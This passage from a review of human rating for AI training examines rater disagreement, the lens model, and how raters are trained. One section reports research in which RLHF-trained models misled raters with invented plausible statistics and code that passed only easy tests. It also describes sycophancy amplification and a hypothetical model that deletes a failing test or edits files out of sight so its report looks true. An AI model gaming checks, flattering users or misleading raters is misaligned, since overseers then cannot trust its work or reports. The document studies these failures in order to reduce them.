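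PluriHarms also contains evidence of stable differences between raters. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict her scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. A rater's own scores therefore contain information about her other judgments that the group average lacks, though some of it may only be how harshly she uses the scale.

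Personal traits are much less informative. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm scores, while men and people with more education or more liberal politics gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

An older dataset compares the public with specialists. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people from a range of ethnic and age groups judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. They removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. (Someone who always gives the same label would have perfect retest agreement.) The remaining 104 raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" marked it as unsafe.

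Specialists who write safety guidelines for raters judged the same conversations. One specialist labeled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The specialists' labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The specialists alone rated 30% of the conversations unsafe, and the crowd alone rated 4% unsafe.

Independent slips can't explain a gap that large. Even if every rater departed from her usual answer 40% of the time, the majority of 104 raters would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Most of the gap must come from dangers that many raters missed or from differences between their standards and the specialists'. Both are plausible. The questions covered misinformation, which a rater can recognize only if she knows the facts. They also covered political controversy and the promotion of brands or celebrities, which many people might not consider unsafe.

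Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error. They asked raters whether they knew the topic of each conversation, and the answers could help. If raters missed more of the cases the specialists rated unsafe on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones, missing knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

Later studies extended this approach to AI-generated images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found low agreement overall, with an average inter-rater reliability of 0.25. Women tended to give slightly higher harm scores than men. The probability that a randomly chosen woman's score would exceed a randomly chosen man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Some groups defined by both age and ethnicity agreed among themselves more than the broader groups did. In *Whose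 View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) released a similar dataset with 1,000 prompts and found significant differences between groups, though these depended on the context.

### How groups use the scale

Two groups may agree on which images are unsafe and still use the middle of a scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed a way to tell these apart. They used ratings of images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful) and compared each group's score, $S$, with a reference verdict, $U$, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. A group orders severity well if a higher score always goes with a greater chance of an unsafe verdict:

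$$P(U=1 \mid S=s_1) \ge P(U=1 \mid S=s_2) \quad \text{for } s_1 > s_2$$

It separates safe from unsafe images well if unsafe ones are more likely to reach any given score:

$$P(S \ge s \mid U=1) \ge P(S \ge s \mid U=0)$$

Suppose the images a group scores 1, 2 or 3 are all equally likely to be unsafe according to the reference. Then we can't learn anything about severity, as the reference defines it, from the group's choice among those scores, but a score of 4 may still be a reliable warning.

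Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared groups' ratings with the verdicts of trained raters who followed written guidelines. Latinx and East Asian groups' severity rankings agreed least with those verdicts, yet these groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. The difference would therefore matter little if a developer reduced the scores to "safe" and "unsafe", but training a model on the raw scores would build the difference into the model.

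The result changed when the reference was the other crowd raters' judgment. Black groups then matched it least, both in ordering severity and in separating safe from unsafe. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective view may miss harms that historically marginalized groups perceive, while the guidelines may cover them. In the lens model, the same raters would have a lower $G$ against the crowd than against the guidelines, even though their knowledge has not changed.

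A second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, suggests how hard these differences are to interpret. Raters aged 18 to 24 matched the crowd best. The researchers who collected the comments had noted that many came from websites popular with young people, who may know the slang. An older rater who misses an insult because they don't know the slang lacks knowledge. Groups for whom religion was important ranked the comments' severity less like the crowd did, which could easily reflect different values. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show why groups differ and recommend adding qualitative research wherever possible.

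Experts also apply different standards. When the experts in the earlier example scored AI responses about mental health, one gave nearly every response the same score for keeping appropriate boundaries, while a colleague gave higher scores. If a developer treated either expert's scores as correct, the other would appear to lack knowledge of their own field.

### A slip, a missed danger or a different standard

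Suppose three raters all give 0 to the more technical of the two reactor prompts. Ben skimmed it. Ana read it carefully but took it for a routine engineering question, because she didn't know the steps it asks for would be dangerous. Dana, a new rater, understood the danger but thinks a chatbot's answer does no harm if only power plant staff could use it.

A retest would identify Ben's slip, because he will usually give the prompt a high score, while Ana and Dana will repeat their zeros.

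A short note explaining what would happen if someone followed the steps will distinguish Ana from Dana, because Ana will raise her score after reading it and Dana will not. Asking them to describe the worst likely outcome also distinguishes them, since Dana can do so and Ana can't. Ana may recognize the danger in the plainer reactor prompt and score it 100, but Dana should score both prompts near 0 because her reason applies to both. The real rater who gave 100 and 0 was therefore probably more like Ana or Ben.

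If the notes appear only on dangerous prompts, raters will soon learn that a note means "score this higher", and Dana may follow that cue. Some notes should therefore explain why an alarming request is harmless, and others should add irrelevant facts. An expert needs to write or check the notes. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise suggest expert review to find content that ordinary raters don't know enough to judge.

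Asking two questions instead of one would also help, because a single harm score combines a prediction about what an answer could lead to with a view about how much risk is acceptable. An expert can check the prediction. A developer who records the two separately can see that Ana and Dana made different predictions but gave the same harm score.

If an engineer's scores are the criterion, the lens model equation gives both women a low $G$, because it treats any stable mismatch with those scores as missing knowledge. A lesson on reactors would help only Ana, since Dana already knows the material. If the developer wants to know what the public considers harmful, Dana's 0 is a valid answer.

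Her role can change this. If the developer hired her to apply a written policy that forbids such answers, her 0 is an error. If she has never learned the policy, she lacks knowledge, and teaching it to her would help. If she knows it but overrules it, she needs a clear instruction about whose standard to apply. Ana's case is simpler, because her score rests on a false belief about what the answer could do. She would want to change the score once she learned the facts, even if the developer had asked only for her own opinion.

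## When raters cannot tell that an answer is wrong

Ana's mistakes can do more damage in training than Ben's because they all favor the same kind of answer. If raters reliably approve confident falsehoods, a model can earn more approval by producing them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real raters. A later reanalysis found serious faults in how the experiment trained the models, although other researchers often cite it as a natural example of the problem.

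### More approval without more accuracy

The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for that choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests each.

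Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how raters checked programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests.

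Then 35 freelancers judged the reading answers, taking up to three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, taking up to ten minutes per program. The raters earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which model had written an answer, and none of them saw the same question twice.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
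|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. (The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

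Carelessness doesn't explain these results. Raters used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup.

The 58.5% error rate in the first row is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. A rater whose usual verdict is correct can't do worse than chance through inconsistency alone, however often she changes her answer. Raters must therefore have usually reached the wrong verdict on many of these questions.

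The trained model's wrong answers also had fewer visible flaws. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later version invented plausible statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test a rater tried.

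### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task scored arguments about a passage without ever receiving the passage. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by learning to sound convincing.

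Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but they used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they took the passages away again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from supplying the full text. Even without the passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the newer model or the added reasoning also made a difference.

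They found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and that a strict length limit may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They argue that popular training software often shortens inputs and that real raters have no time to check long sources. The second point is fair, but even a hurried rater can look something up in the passage, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The critique does less to weaken the measurements of the raters, who had the passage and still accepted far more wrong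 answers after RLHF, whatever made those answers persuasive.

### Cues that win approval

Other experiments changed one feature of an answer at a time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate, from a model's explanation alone, the chance that its answer was correct. One experiment varied the explanation's length and how confident it sounded. Longer explanations and more confident ones both made people more certain that the answer was correct, although the extra length did not indicate a better answer.

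The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that answers sounded unsure when that confidence was low. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may have trusted confident answers just as before, but confidence was now a valid cue to correctness. $G$ depends on the task as well as the rater, so it can rise without the rater being taught anything.

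Explanations may be less misleading than they first appear. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. They conclude that explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. But their reported accuracy figures imply that an explanation in favor of the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers only from 53% to 58%. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, the second increase could easily be chance. Overall accuracy was still only 58%. (Arguments both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%.)

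Citations are a clearer case of a cue that people misread. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes between answers from AI systems that search the web. In about 800 of the conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. In a Bradley-Terry model, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. With either coefficient, an answer one unit higher on the normalized scale wins about 57% of votes instead of 50%. These are correlations, so answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that neither the quality nor the political leaning of cited news outlets had a significant effect on votes.

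Researchers judging answers in their own fields behaved differently in *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. They preferred citations that supported the text, and length was less strongly associated with their choices, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.334 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of citations raised it by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect. Expertise is a likely reason for the contrast with Search Arena, but the questions were also different.

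People can also favor sycophantic responses, which flatter or excessively agree with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a 2025 version of the paper, participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested it on factual questions while a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to prioritize accuracy over agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree. People who used the version told to prioritize accuracy to discuss policy or get feedback on emails found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions. The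 discussions were about contested opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, so people were not marking it down for correct facts.

This preference for agreement has limits. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as responses went from critical to mildly affirming, then fell once the flattery became obvious. The most sycophantic version scored no higher than the one with no special instructions. Raters may recognize heavy flattery and still reward mild flattery.

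For an individual label, most of these cues matter only a little. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a rule that favors the longer response reproduces only about 57% of the human labels in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena. These preferences are also not always errors. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, treats many of these effects as part of how people judge, not as labeling mistakes. A preference for lists and a warm tone may be correct if the criterion is what users enjoy reading, but it misleads when the label is supposed to reflect accuracy.

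### What raters believe about the system

A rater can also be wrong about the system she is helping to train. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who sees the car drive the cliff road safely may prefer that route. Her preference is a good label if the car will always drive that well, but dangerous if it will copy the route imperfectly.

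To test whether such beliefs affect labels, they showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$).

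The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, after attention checks and some trimming to equalize the groups, and used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study, which did not involve chatbots, shows that beliefs about a system can shift labels, but it gives little indication of how much they do so in ordinary work.

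In a separate simulation, a software agent learned to cross a grid with cliffs while random errors disturbed its moves. The agent usually did best when trained on labels based on the true error rate. In one exception, when one move in ten was random, it scored higher with labels based on the assumption of perfect control (3.1) than with labels based on the true error rate (1.5). Accurate beliefs are therefore a sensible aim, but they don't guarantee better training.

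### An overlooked cue or missing information

A rater can approve a wrong answer for two different reasons. She may see the decisive cue but ignore it or give it too little weight, which lowers $G$. Or she may see nothing that shows the answer is wrong, which lowers predictability ($R_e$).

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The AI's code sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item. A rater tries it on 1, 2, 3, gets 2, and approves it. But for 3, 7, 7 the function returns 7 instead of 3. The fault is visible in the code, and a test that repeats the largest number would expose it. A short lesson on testing for duplicates and empty lists could correct how this rater checks code.

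Suppose the AI has to repair a program so that all its tests pass. One version fixes the fault, while another deletes the failing test. Both report that every test now passes, and the rater sees only that report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a similar case, in which a model changes a file out of the rater's sight to make its answer appear true. Because the two reports are identical, teaching the rater cannot help her tell the versions apart, and she needs to see which files changed.

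The lens model equation shows how much the choice of remedy matters. If the first rater has a $G$ of 0.4, with $R_e$ and $R_s$ both at 0.9, her achievement is $0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.32$. Teaching that raised $G$ to 0.9 would bring it to 0.73. If the second rater has a $G$ and $R_s$ of 0.9 but an $R_e$ of only 0.3, her achievement is 0.24. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.27, but information that raised $R_e$ to 0.9 would bring it to 0.73.

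A developer can tell the two apart by giving an expert exactly what the rater saw, with the same time limit. If the expert does much better, the rater probably needs teaching. If the expert also fails, the developer should add information or time. The raters in the reading experiment probably needed time. The truth was in the passage, but its 5,000 tokens take about a quarter of an hour to read, and the raters had three minutes. The raters in the driving study lacked information, because a short clip doesn't show how reliably the car will drive later.

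Raters given new information may also need teaching, because a list of changed files is of little use to someone who can't read code. Raters can also overlook information they already have. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that people had labeled as factually consistent. When a language model suggested possible errors for people to review, 128 of the summaries turned out to contain inconsistencies. The original raters could have missed these because they rushed or because they didn't know what to look for, and only a retest would show which.

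Teaching raters to be suspicious is not enough. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who used an unhelpful assistant noticed that it was often wrong, yet it still persuaded them in 61% of final trials. Across all the assistants in the study, participants' accuracy in the final trials was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between noticing a problem and resisting it. Training also has to give raters a better cue to rely on, such as a test they can run.

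### Agreement on the wrong answer

Wen and colleagues report that raters' verdicts in the programming task had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were the only thing linking the verdicts, they would correlate with one another at only about $0.49 \times 0.49 = 0.24$. The rest of the agreement must come from something else the raters shared, probably the habit of trying a few simple inputs. Most raters will give the same wrong verdict on a program that passes those inputs and fails on harder ones, so a majority vote would not help.

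Missing information has the same effect. If raters see only a report that each program passed all its tests, they will probably approve every program. They can agree with each other perfectly and repeat their own verdicts perfectly, even though some of the programs are broken.

### Why training moves toward the error

The reward model learns the raters' shared preference, and further training then acts on it. Let $c$ be a cue, such as how confident an answer sounds, and $r$ the learned reward. In the idealized form of RLHF, where $\lambda$ is again the strength of the drift penalty, the average level of the cue changes as the penalty weakens by

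$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{d(1/\lambda)} = \mathrm{Cov}(c, r)$$

The covariance is taken over the answers the model currently gives. If the confident ones among those answers tend to score higher, training makes the model sound more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a result of this kind by Shapira and colleagues, who used it to explain how training amplifies sycophancy.

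A shared false belief can reverse the training signal instead of just weakening it, as inconsistency does. In the warfarin example, when half the raters were like Ana, 60% of the labels favored the false answer. Suppose the original model gives that answer 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$, so the trained model gives it about 86% of the time. If all the raters were like Ben, 20% of the labels would still be wrong, but the same training would almost eliminate the false answer.

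Real systems show milder versions of this drift. Kirk and colleagues also tested personalized fine-tuning, which adapts a model to individual users, in their follow-up study of PRISM participants. The fine-tuning made responses about a third longer and raised their sycophancy score from 2.17 to 2.70 in the baseline type of conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Chandna and colleagues caution that failures in deployed systems have come from training on users' feedback, which differs from paid raters' labels.

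A reward model can also exaggerate the preferences it learns from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favored vague and jargon-filled responses far more than people did. Correcting for one cue may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that penalizing length can redirect training toward flattery or a confident tone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead, accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

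## Experiments in training judges and raters

A rater like Ana, who doesn't know what makes an answer right, needs teaching, and some kinds work better than others. Psychologists who use the lens model distinguish three kinds of feedback. From outcome feedback, people learn whether each judgment was right or wrong. From cognitive feedback, they learn how they weigh the cues. From task information, they learn how the cues relate to the criterion.

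Suppose Ana has picked the false answer about ibuprofen and warfarin. She would learn from outcome feedback that she was wrong, and from cognitive feedback that she nearly always picks the more confident answer. She would learn from task information that confidence is a poor guide to medical accuracy, and that she should check what each answer claims about the two drugs.

### Learning in 163 tasks

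Karelaia and Hogarth found 163 tasks with results from both the first and the last round of practice. People made 103 practice judgments on average. The product $G \times R_s$, which measures the judge's contribution to achievement, rose by 0.20 from a starting level of 0.51.

| Feedback | Tasks | $G \times R_s$ at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
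| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The raw gains can mislead because the groups started at different levels, and people who start low have more room to improve. Outcome feedback looks worse than no feedback in this comparison, which also overstates the benefit of task information, whose group started lowest. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore adjusted for the starting level and for features of the task. After the adjustment, task information was still associated with an extra gain of about 0.1 in $G \times R_s$, but not with a significant extra gain in achievement. They found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback helped, though with only ten tasks that gave no feedback, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

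A gain in the product could come from either knowledge ($G$) or consistency ($R_s$), but practice seems to improve knowledge more. The gap between tasks with and without practice was 0.15 for $G$ and 0.05 for $R_s$, and both gaps remained significant after adjusting for the predictability of the task and for unmodeled knowledge. Groups that were less consistent at the start also tended to be less consistent at the end, with a correlation of 0.74.

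Outcome feedback may fail in uncertain tasks because it is noisy. If even the best policy is right only 70% of the time, someone who uses it will be told she is wrong on three judgments in ten and may abandon it. To find a statistically significant difference between this policy and one that is right 60% of the time, she would need about 170 judgments with each. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier studies in which outcome feedback helped in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones.

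*Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue* (Rudestam, Sherman and Jarnecke, 1974) compared feedback about outcomes with feedback about the structure of the task. In the experiment, 96 people sorted human-like figures into categories using four facial cues, whose weighted sum determined the correct category. Some people learned only whether they were right, or which category was correct. Others learned the value of each cue or the formula that linked the cues to the categories. Feedback about the task's structure produced more knowledge, better control over that knowledge (the consistency term) and more accurate judgments than outcome feedback did.

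Knowledge and consistency may have risen together because people who are still searching for a rule keep changing their weights, which lowers $R_s$. Once they know the rule, they can stop changing them. If so, task information would do little for Ben, who already knows the rule. The experimenters also had an exact formula to give people. Nobody has such a formula for the quality of a chatbot's answer, so raters get their task information from guidelines and examples.

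### Pairs of people who disagree

Raters also learn from one another, for example in meetings where they compare labels and discuss the differences. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) reviews experiments that resemble such meetings, including Brehmer's. Two people first practice separately on tasks that teach them different policies, without knowing that the policies differ. Then, for each new case, they judge alone, tell each other their answers and, if the answers differ, discuss the case until they reach a joint answer. Each then makes a private final judgment. If the task has a correct answer, they see it at the end.

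Brehmer's pairs kept disagreeing because each person became less consistent as the policies converged. In the two-rater version of the lens model equation, these two changes can cancel out. If the match between the policies rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while each person's consistency falls from 0.9 to 0.67, the correlation between their judgments stays at about 0.40.

The outcome also depended on whether the pair could check their answers. When one person started with the best policy and the task was highly predictable, the other person learned that policy. In less predictable tasks, even the person with the best policy drifted away from it at first and returned only after feedback. Without feedback, pairs sometimes compromised, which reduced their conflict with no visible loss of accuracy.

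These results may not apply to meetings of raters, because the experiments mostly used artificial tasks and policies that people had only just learned, although Brehmer noted that many of the findings also held in real tasks. If they do apply, raters may need practice after a meeting before their agreement improves. Meeting without an answer key would also be risky, because Ana and Carla, who is a pharmacist, could settle on a policy between their own. They would then agree more often, but Carla's labels would get worse.

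Hammond and Brehmer built a computer program called POLICY, which let two people see their own and each other's cue weights, change them and find out how the change would affect their disagreement. Dhami and Olsson report that this kind of feedback can reduce conflict faster. A developer with enough labels per rater to estimate cue weights could give raters the same kind of feedback.

### Right-or-wrong feedback on AI text

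A recent experiment with AI text gave more favorable results for outcome feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which the person had written. One group learned the answer after each pair, while the control group saw their results only at the end.

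The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer also rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group did not improve. People without feedback did worst when they were most confident, and several were wrong on most pairs, apparently because they stuck to a mistaken strategy.

Milička and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on both knowledge and consistency, but their data suggest that knowledge improved. Many participants assumed that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when this assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, they were about three times as high. People had learned to rely less on a misleading cue, which is a change in policy.

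This result need not contradict Karelaia and Hogarth's. Participants began with false beliefs, which a run of confident errors exposes quickly. The feedback screen also showed both passages again with their true sources, so participants could compare them and work out some task information for themselves.

Examples with explanations may work better than general advice. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested three short lessons on the same kind of task. One listed useful and misleading cues, another had people guess the source of three texts and then read an explanation, and the third did the same with pairs of texts. According to Milička and colleagues, accuracy rose after all three, but the rise was significant only for the lesson with single texts.

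### Written guidelines and taught rules

Sufficiently detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement between raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups, which labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Inter-rater agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
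| Use your personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than personal judgment, probably because raters filled its gaps with their own views. Röttger and colleagues conclude that detailed guidelines can get raters to apply "a specified belief" instead of their own.

The experiment measured only inter-rater agreement, but agreement this high also limits how inconsistent the raters could have been. If their slips were independent, a 93.7% agreement rate implies an average flip rate of at most about 3%, or 6% if the slips were concentrated on a few hard posts. The experiment does not show whether the people who wrote the guidelines would have accepted the labels, because twenty people could have misread the same sentence in the same way.

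Gaps in guidelines can be hard to find once the labeling is done. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports low agreement among linguists in training who labeled evaluative language. The guidelines had not specified whether to label explicit evaluations, implicit ones or both, and the researchers struggled to assess the labels because they did not know what the raters had focused on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record both the label and the guideline they applied to each item. If two raters cite different guidelines, the guidelines may need an order of priority. If they cite the same guideline but give different labels, its wording may be unclear or one of them may have made a mistake.

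Training can change preference labels too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short paths of a vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. The study used two rules for comparing paths. One favors the path that has collected more points, and the other favors the path with the better decisions, even if those decisions have not yet earned points. Showing people the number that one rule uses, beside each path, moved their choices toward that rule. Teaching them to calculate the number, with a worked example and practice with feedback, had the same effect.

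What people learned in one game did not always carry over to another. When labeling paths in the second game, people who had learned the points rule still followed it more closely than an untrained group, but those who had learned the harder rule did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game tired people out. This suggests testing whether safety raters can apply a lesson to types of requests it did not cover.

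These experiments measured how well people's labels fit the rule they were taught. That fit depends on both knowing the rule and applying it consistently. The experiments did not test whether people repeated their choices. A better fit also didn't guarantee a better reward model. In the single-game experiment, labels from people who had learned the points rule fit it better than the control group's labels did, but reward models trained on the better-fitting labels performed comparatively poorly.

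### Qualification tests and calibration rounds

Some projects select raters who already do well instead of teaching everyone. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for people who could judge document summaries among the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 200 candidates read definitions with good and bad examples, restated the instructions in their own words and judged three summaries on six qualities. Only 26 passed the attention check and differed from the researchers' own ratings at most once. These 26 then received ten longer tasks with four summaries each, and 12 finished all ten.

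Eight of the 12 completed 30 more tasks. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for people who had not gone through the selection. But on a sample of 50 questions, the selected group's scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with expert judgments. The 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, about the width expected from ten data points, so the true correlation could be fairly high or negative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee correct labels.

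GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' judgments at 0.83, so those judgments were not simply noise. The selected raters may have shared a way of scoring that differed from the experts'. Their high agreement with each other shows that the procedure removed a lot of carelessness, but it isn't evidence that the procedure found people who knew more about what the experts were looking for.

Passing a test once doesn't ensure careful work afterward. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) describes a seven-question test on sentences that earlier raters had labeled unanimously. Most workers in the next, open round were still careless and rushed to collect their pay. The researchers therefore added one item with a known label for every four summaries and kept checking each batch. These items measure accuracy. When someone passes the test but later misses equally easy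 items, inattention is a more likely cause than lack of knowledge.

For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), raters completed a tutorial and a quiz on stories that experts had labeled. After each batch, the researchers checked agreement and working time, graded the work of unusual raters by hand, and replaced about 360 responses from people who failed these checks. Hand grading matters because a filter based on agreement alone would remove Carla from a group of people like Ana.

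Calibration rounds, in which raters practice on shared examples before the real work, are often meant to produce agreement. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which several raters label the same documents, then the organizers measure inter-rater agreement and revise the guidelines to resolve ambiguities. Raters who join later practice on documents with reference labels, which also tests their accuracy if those labels are right.

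*EduIllustrate* (2026), a study of AI-written science and mathematics lessons, used a shorter version. Its 20 raters saw one good and one bad example for each of seven qualities. The researchers went ahead after a pilot produced an alpha above 0.60, which measures only agreement between raters.

*Thomson* (2026) recommends a similar process, also meant to raise inter-rater agreement, for experts whose labels will guide an AI judge. A language model drafts the guidelines, people revise them against a list of eight common faults, and the model checks them again. The list includes unconscious bias, which an agreement score would not reveal if every expert picked up the same bias from the guidelines.

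Many projects do not report any training. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine learning papers in social computing and found no information about interactive training for raters in 63 of 74 cases. This makes it hard to compare methods across published datasets.

### Rubrics that leave the weighing to a formula

A rubric can ask raters to judge several features separately and let a formula combine the scores. Lv and colleagues, who studied research reports written by AI, use a weighted average:

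$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is the score for feature $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The formula applies the same weights every time, so it removes one source of inconsistency. It can't correct an accuracy score from a rater who missed a false claim.

The older studies of judgment give some reason to expect a rubric to help, since formulas that copied people's policies generally did better than the people themselves. But Lv and colleagues had an AI model score the features and tested whether the totals matched experts' preferences, so their results don't show whether a rubric makes human raters more consistent. A test of that would have the same people label the same answers twice with the rubric and twice with a single overall score.

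Bad rubric weights would put the same error into every rater's labels. Suppose a rubric gives accuracy 40% of the weight, and clarity, tone and completeness 20% each. An answer containing a dangerous falsehood about warfarin scores 1 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for everything else. A correct but clumsy answer scores 10 for accuracy and 4 for everything else. Both get 6.4 overall. A separate rule that fails any answer with a dangerous error would avoid this.

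### How agreement can rise on a wrong rule

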